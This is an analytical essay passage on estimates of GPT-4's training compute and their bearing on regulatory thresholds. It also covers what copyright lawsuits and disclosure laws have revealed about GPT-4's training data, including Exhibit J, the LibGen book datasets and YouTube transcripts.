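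Later versions of the claim support this reading. *A Really Big Computer* (Hotz, blogging as geohot, 2023) gives the same chips and roughly the same duration but a higher total. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) keeps SemiAnalysis's total and duration but reduces the number of chips by a fifth.

| Account | A100 chips | Days | Total operations | Share of top speed this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
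| Leaked summary, July 2023 | 25,000 | 90 to 100 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 32 to 35% |
| geohot, August 2023 | 25,000 | 90 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 49% |
| Patel and Nishball, June 2024 | 20,000 | 90 to 100 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 40 to 44% |

SemiAnalysis probably calculated its total from the parameters and tokens, not from the hardware, because the total stayed the same to three digits when the cluster was smaller. All the implied shares are ordinary for a large training run, so they can't be used to tell which account is right.

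The comparison can still rule out larger mistakes. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters in the first calculation gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. 25,000 A100s would have had to run at more than twice their top speed to do that many in 95 days. The leaked figures for size, training tokens and hardware can therefore all be right only if GPT-4 is a mixture of experts.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Many researchers take their figure for GPT-4's training compute from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the training hardware and duration, and marks the estimate "Low-precision".

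Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its methods, uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" entry, because the training duration and hardware come from "secondhand reporting". For entries in this category, Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true value lies within a factor of 31 of its estimate. For GPT-4, that range is 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The lower end is about twice GPT-3's compute, and the upper end is above Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released two years after GPT-4.

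That range is surely wider than the evidence requires, since it comes from a broad category rather than a calculation for GPT-4. But people who quote the 2.1 × 10²⁵ figure usually leave out both labels, and so treat a second-hand estimate as a measurement.

Epoch AI's number also doesn't confirm the leak, because it very likely came from the leaked summary or from a source that relied on it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an article based on Epoch AI's database, says GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, the same range as in the summary.

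A clear statement from a former OpenAI employee would be far better evidence. Lee was still using Epoch AI's estimates in December 2025, nearly three years after the launch, which suggests that the institute had no official figure to replace them. A former employee could still have confirmed some of the details elsewhere.

### Estimates that don't depend on the leak

Altman's remark also allows a rough estimate of compute. If OpenAI spent exactly $100 million on A100s for the final run, at $1 to $2 an hour, it would have bought 50 million to 100 million chip-hours. Epoch AI says large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of the chips' top speed, so the chips would have done between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

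The assumption about A100s is fairly safe, because Nvidia hadn't yet put the H100 on general sale when pre-training ended. The assumption about the money is weaker. If half of it went on experiments, staff and failed runs, the lower end of the estimate falls to about 0.8 × 10²⁵. Altman also said "more than" $100 million, so the upper end could be higher.

Inflection, a start-up competing with OpenAI, said that it had trained its model Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ that Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model. If the newer model used at least as much compute as the old one, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. But Inflection would have needed a figure for GPT-4's compute to work out the percentage, and it may have used the leaked total.

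Models of similar ability offer a looser comparison. Epoch AI calculates 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 1.8 × 10²⁵ for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, using the sizes and token counts the companies published. Patel and Nishball considered both models roughly at GPT-4's level. Both came out in 2024, when developers could get more ability from the same compute, so a 2022 model might have needed more compute to reach that level, although a mixture of experts might have needed less.

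Epoch AI makes this comparison more systematically. It fits a curve to the test scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce another model's scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

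None of these methods could distinguish 2 × 10²⁵ from 3 × 10²⁵, but they make a total of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ unlikely. The leaked figure is well within the range they allow, which supports it better than the close match between the two calculations does.

### OpenAI's forecasting chart in absolute numbers

Every figure in the last two columns of the table depends on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which is used to convert the fractions on OpenAI's loss chart into numbers of operations. The times also assume that the chips ran at a third of their top speed.

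| Run | Fraction of GPT-4's compute | Operations, if GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Time on A100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end of the chart | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 chip for 20 seconds |
| Largest small run in the loss forecast | 1/10,000 | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 100 chips for about 2 days |
| Largest small run in the coding forecast | 1/1,000 | 2.1 × 10²² | 1,000 chips for about 2 days |
| GPT-3, for comparison | About 1/67 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1,000 chips for 35 days |
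| GPT-4 | 1 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 chips for about 94 days |

If GPT-4 used twice as much compute as estimated, so did every other run on the chart. The fitted line would keep its shape, because it depends only on each run's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI's forecast would be just as accurate. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, the twofold error would move every point by about 3 per cent of the axis's width.

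By the same rough conversion, a well-equipped university could have afforded the largest run behind the loss forecast, although OpenAI may have needed hundreds of other runs to find good settings. If OpenAI had published its methods, an outside group could therefore have tried a similar forecast with runs up to that size, but it couldn't have trained GPT-4 to check the forecast.

### GPT-4 as a yardstick

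Researchers now use GPT-4's estimated compute as a unit for measuring newer projects. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. An Epoch AI study of how large training runs could become by 2030 found that the power supply of a single very large site would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, or about 500 to 15,000 times GPT-4's estimated total.

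These comparisons would still be useful if the estimate of GPT-4's compute were off by a factor of two. Fairwater would manage about 12 or 46 runs a month instead of 23, and either number would show how much computing power has grown since 2022. The error matters more when researchers use GPT-4 to estimate another model's compute. Epoch AI describes the compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as similar to GPT-4's, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 starts from an earlier Claude model that it also compares to GPT-4. A mistake about GPT-4 could therefore affect other estimates that appear to be independent.

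A difference in total parameters can overstate the difference in computation between two models. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* compared Epoch AI's estimate of about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4, a ninefold difference. But if GPT-4 used only 280 billion parameters per token and GPT-4o uses all of its 200 billion, computation per token fell by less than a third.

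### The thresholds in regulation

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, because a developer can calculate it before testing what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places additional safety duties on its provider. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in a law later that year.

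Epoch AI's estimate puts GPT-4's training compute at about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. If the true total were half the estimate, GPT-4 would be only 5 per cent above the European threshold, and a slightly larger error would put it below. If the true total were double the estimate, GPT-4 would still be well under the American threshold. However, Epoch AI's official margin of error for speculative entries is far too wide to establish whether GPT-4 exceeds either threshold.

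OpenAI knows how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so the uncertainty affects outsiders who want to work out which models a law covers. Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably passed 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. It used GPT-4's test scores, among others, to decide which other models to examine.

How people count compute can matter more than a twofold error in the estimate. The leaked summary's 2 trillion extra tokens for image training would add about 15 per cent to the total if they used the same 280 billion parameters, and a regulator would have to decide whether to include them. Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters for every token, a common mistake with mixtures of experts, would raise the estimate to 1.4 × 10²⁶ and put GPT-4 above both thresholds.

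## What courts and disclosure laws have brought out

OpenAI could decline to tell a journalist whether GPT-4's training data contained pirated material, but since 2024 it has had to give training data, internal messages and testimony to newspapers and authors who are suing it. Most of this material is sealed, and the public court records vary in reliability. Complaints contain only allegations. Testimony is sworn, but the public mostly sees passages chosen by one side's lawyers. Judges have made findings about how OpenAI handled evidence, but none about what text GPT-4 was trained on.

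### The copyright cases

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases were brought together in April 2025 before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles evidence disputes. The cases cover seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, including GPT-4.

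The main question is whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule on it without a trial. He had not ruled by 11 November, though he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) uses the GPT-4 technical report as evidence. It quotes OpenAI's refusal to describe its dataset, along with Sutskever's remark about competition, and alleges that the secrecy hid from copyright owners which works OpenAI had copied. Whatever OpenAI's motive, this was one effect of the secrecy, since a publisher can't look for its articles in a dataset nobody has described.

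### The GPT-4 outputs that the Times filed

In Exhibit J, The New York Times (2023) filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. For each example, it gave GPT-4 the first part of an article and compared GPT-4's continuation with the rest.

The first example is a 2012 article about Apple's factories. The prompt was several paragraphs long and stopped mid-sentence. GPT-4 got the next few words slightly wrong, then reproduced more than 300 words exactly. Another prompt, only seven words long, introduced the "greatest hits" of Hoan Ton-That. GPT-4 correctly continued with an obscure iPhone game and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photos, details nobody could guess from the prompt.

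Some of the copies were less exact. GPT-4 reproduced several paragraphs of an article about Asian giant hornets, but where the original describes a man finding one on his porch, GPT-4 wrote about scientists meeting in an office building. Someone who hadn't read the article couldn't have told the copied text from the invented text.

In its first public answer, in January 2024, OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts and picked the best results from many attempts, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI added in a court filing that the Times hadn't disclosed its settings and had reordered some of the outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles*. The Times replied that the opening words or sentences of an article were enough of a prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes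 OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). Two years later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit.

OpenAI's objections bear on how often GPT-4 copies articles, but hardly on whether it was trained on them. A prompt containing an article's opening can't supply the next 300 words, however many times it is tried. Exhibit J is therefore strong evidence that the text of these articles was in GPT-4's training data. Like the memorisation tests on novels, it doesn't show whether OpenAI took the text from the publisher's website or from copies elsewhere.

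### How often the models copy

Both sides have since searched users' conversations for copied text and tried to make the models produce it. OpenAI summarised the results in two 2026 briefs, both titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*. One covers the authors' cases. The other covers the news cases and is the source of the figures for news articles.

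| Works | Who ran the test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 word-for-word copies |
| Books | OpenAI's expert | Searched outputs from the same number of conversations | 14 copied passages, the longest 122 words |
| Books | The authors' side | Searched 108 million conversations | 31 copied passages |
| News articles | Experts for three groups of publishers | More than 250 million prompts, some to unreleased models | Partial copies of less than 2.6% of the articles |
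| Books | The authors' expert | More than 5.3 million prompts, mostly passages from the books | Longest copy 1,899 words, from *A Game of Thrones* |

The first result equals roughly one conversation in 830,000. It suggests that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles, but it is weak evidence about the training data. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and runs a filter that checks their output against passages they are prone to copy, so a model trained on every article in the case could still produce a very low rate.

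The publishers also dispute the sample. In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced millions of those the publishers had requested. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those earlier outputs would better show what the models had memorised.

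PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the publishers put the number of articles taken at 10.8 million. If the 2.6 per cent limit applies to a collection of that size, the experts could have extracted parts of up to about 280,000 articles. The briefs don't give separate results for GPT-4 in any of these tests.

### What OpenAI has told the court about its data

OpenAI's briefs disclose a little more than the 2023 report. For pre-training, OpenAI used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public index of billions of web pages, and built new datasets from many other kinds of websites. Both contained some news articles. In the authors' cases, OpenAI confirms that the models after GPT-3.5 used Common Crawl and other public websites. GPT-4 is one of those models, so Common Crawl is the first large source OpenAI has named for it. It was an obvious guess, because it had also supplied most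 of GPT-3's training text.

OpenAI also says it removed exact and nearly identical copies of texts for GPT-3. For later models it also searched for repeated phrases, such as a passage that many book reviews quote, so that the model wouldn't train on the same words too often. It avoids reusing an excerpt until the model has gone through the whole training set. Neither brief gives the number of tokens in GPT-4's data or the share from each source.

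According to the same brief, a model encodes what it learns in "up to trillions of parameters". This is consistent with the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, but the sentence describes OpenAI's models in general.

### The deleted book datasets

The authors' case has revealed the origin of Books1 and Books2, datasets that OpenAI described in the GPT-3 paper only as collections of books from the internet. They came from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that offers pirated books. According to the authors' brief, Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2" internally and changed the names for publication. OpenAI accepts that the books came from LibGen but argues that training on them was fair use.

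OpenAI says GPT-4 was not trained on the datasets of LibGen books. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said GPT-3.5 was the last model trained on them. In its September 2026 brief, it repeated that only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, of the seven models in the case, were trained on them. The plaintiff authors' brief also links the datasets to those two models.

The claim that GPT-4 did not use the LibGen datasets is fairly well supported, though no judge has made a finding on it. According to a 2024 letter from OpenAI's lawyers, revised in 2025, OpenAI last used the datasets in late 2021. That was probably before GPT-4's training run began. A false statement on this point would be risky for OpenAI, because the opposing lawyers have questioned its witnesses under oath and inspected training data. The dates don't settle the matter independently, because OpenAI didn't delete the datasets until July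 2022, when GPT-4's pre-training was almost over, so they still existed while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4's data.

OpenAI has ruled out one pirate library as a source for GPT-4, but not pirated books in general. It concedes that some or all of the authors' books, or parts of them, are on the public websites it used for later models, so GPT-4 could have learned from an unauthorised copy of a novel that Common Crawl had collected. Class Plaintiffs also describe a second download of books that they treat as piracy, but its source is blacked out, and the readable text doesn't reveal whether GPT-4 was trained on it.

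The parties have argued for much longer about why OpenAI deleted the datasets than about which models used them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI lawsuits, quotes OpenAI's lawyers as writing in 2024 that the datasets were deleted "due to their non-use". OpenAI later withdrew the phrase and maintained that the reasons were confidential legal advice. According to ArcaMax, a news syndication site, Wang noted that OpenAI said it had never deleted any other training dataset. In November 2025 she ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep the reasons confidential, but she found no basis for the authors' claim that the advice had furthered a crime or fraud. The blog reported that, by her reasoning, the deletion could be evidence that OpenAI knowingly infringed copyright.

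In its letter to the court three months before that ruling, OpenAI accused the authors' lawyers of contradicting themselves, because in a similar case they had attacked Anthropic for keeping pirated books it no longer used. By then OpenAI had recovered the datasets and given them to the lawyers.

Class Plaintiffs attribute the deletion to legal concerns. If they are right, OpenAI was worried about pirated books the summer GPT-4 finished pre-training. That would help explain why the company left LibGen out of GPT-4's data, and why two of the people credited with legal work on GPT-4 also worked on its pre-training data.

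### Inspecting the training data

The opposing lawyers have been able to examine OpenAI's training data, under tight restrictions, since Wang ordered an inspection in 2024. According to News Plaintiffs, the Times asked in February 2024 for a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered an inspection instead. At a hearing that September, OpenAI's lawyers told Wang that the company had no tools to search the data efficiently and proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops.

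The publishers now accuse OpenAI of misleading the court. They allege that it could search its data all along and had already looked for their articles, and they rely on testimony that an OpenAI representative, Vincent Monaco, gave in April 2026. Wang had ordered him to testify again after finding him poorly prepared the first time. That finding is public, but the crucial passages of his second testimony are blacked out, so readers can't check whether they support the accusation.

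In September 2026 the court released parts of the publishers' filings that had been blacked out. CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered "ah nice" when he heard that employees had found a way around the Times' paywall. An internal message is better evidence than an allegation, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI used the method to collect training data or, if it did, for which model.

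### What the public can read

Outsiders can read the complaints, Exhibit J and redacted versions of the main briefs, but not the training data, the records of the sandbox searches or most of the testimony. The redactions cover even basic facts, such as the number of books OpenAI downloaded, which is blacked out in the authors' brief. Whole pages of that brief's factual section contain little besides references to sealed evidence.

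More may come out, because most of the case materials remain sealed, according to an unnamed lawyer cited in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. The article predicts months of argument over further releases. But Stein could decide the fair use question without describing GPT-4's data in detail, because OpenAI has agreed, for the purposes of its motion, not to dispute that it trained some of its models on at least one of the authors' books.

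### The YouTube transcripts

In April 2024 The New York Times reported, in *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.*, that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and used the text to train GPT-4. According to the article, OpenAI was running short of good English text and built a speech recognition program called Whisper to make the transcripts. Brockman helped collect the videos, and some employees discussed whether this might break YouTube's rules.

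OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the story, but said it curates a unique dataset for each of its models. Google, which owns YouTube, said it prohibits unauthorised scraping or downloading of videos and didn't know about OpenAI's practices. The Times reported that some Google employees did know but didn't object, partly because Google had used YouTube transcripts to train its own models.

The article relied on unnamed sources, and the newspaper was already suing OpenAI, which gave it an interest in the subject. But the account is specific, and OpenAI had a good opportunity to deny it. The article is credible evidence, though much weaker than a document or sworn statement.

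At 150 words a minute, transcripts of a million hours of continuous speech would contain roughly 9 billion words, or 12 billion tokens. That is as much text as Books1, but only about 0.1 per cent of the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to the leaked account. The transcripts could still have been valuable, because people talk differently from the way they write.

OpenAI's description of its data could cover the transcripts. YouTube videos are publicly available in the sense that anyone can watch them, and OpenAI's system card also mentions "created" data, which might include text OpenAI produced from audio. But a reader of the 2023 report would have had no reason to think of YouTube.

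### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It covers systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and was still selling access to it when the law took effect, so the law as written applies to GPT-4.

The summary must cover twelve subjects, including the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of items, when the developer collected the data, and whether it includes copyrighted, licensed or personal material. A full summary for GPT-4 would be far more informative than the report's single sentence on the model's data. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", allows ranges instead of exact numbers, and sets no penalty of its own.

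OpenAI still describes its training data publicly in broad categories. Its help pages list information from the public internet, information from partnerships with other companies, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The first two correspond to the public and licensed data in the 2023 report. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of GPT-4's data under the law, so its court briefs, which name Common Crawl, are still more specific.

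### The European training summary

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Unlike the Act's additional safety duties, this requirement doesn't depend on whether training compute exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so uncertainty about GPT-4's compute doesn't affect it.

Unlike the California law, the European Commission's template requires a large company that collects text from the web to list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it used, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. For GPT-4, such a list could show whether OpenAI had collected text from nytimes.com or from a pirate library. Other requirements are vaguer. Companies report the amount of text only in broad bands, and the middle band, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, would include both GPT-3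 and a model trained on thirty times as much text.

OpenAI may never publish such a summary for GPT-4. The duty to publish one took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the European market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI scheduled the last GPT-4 snapshot for shutdown in October 2026, before that deadline, and it is unclear from the Act whether a company must still publish a summary for a model it has withdrawn.
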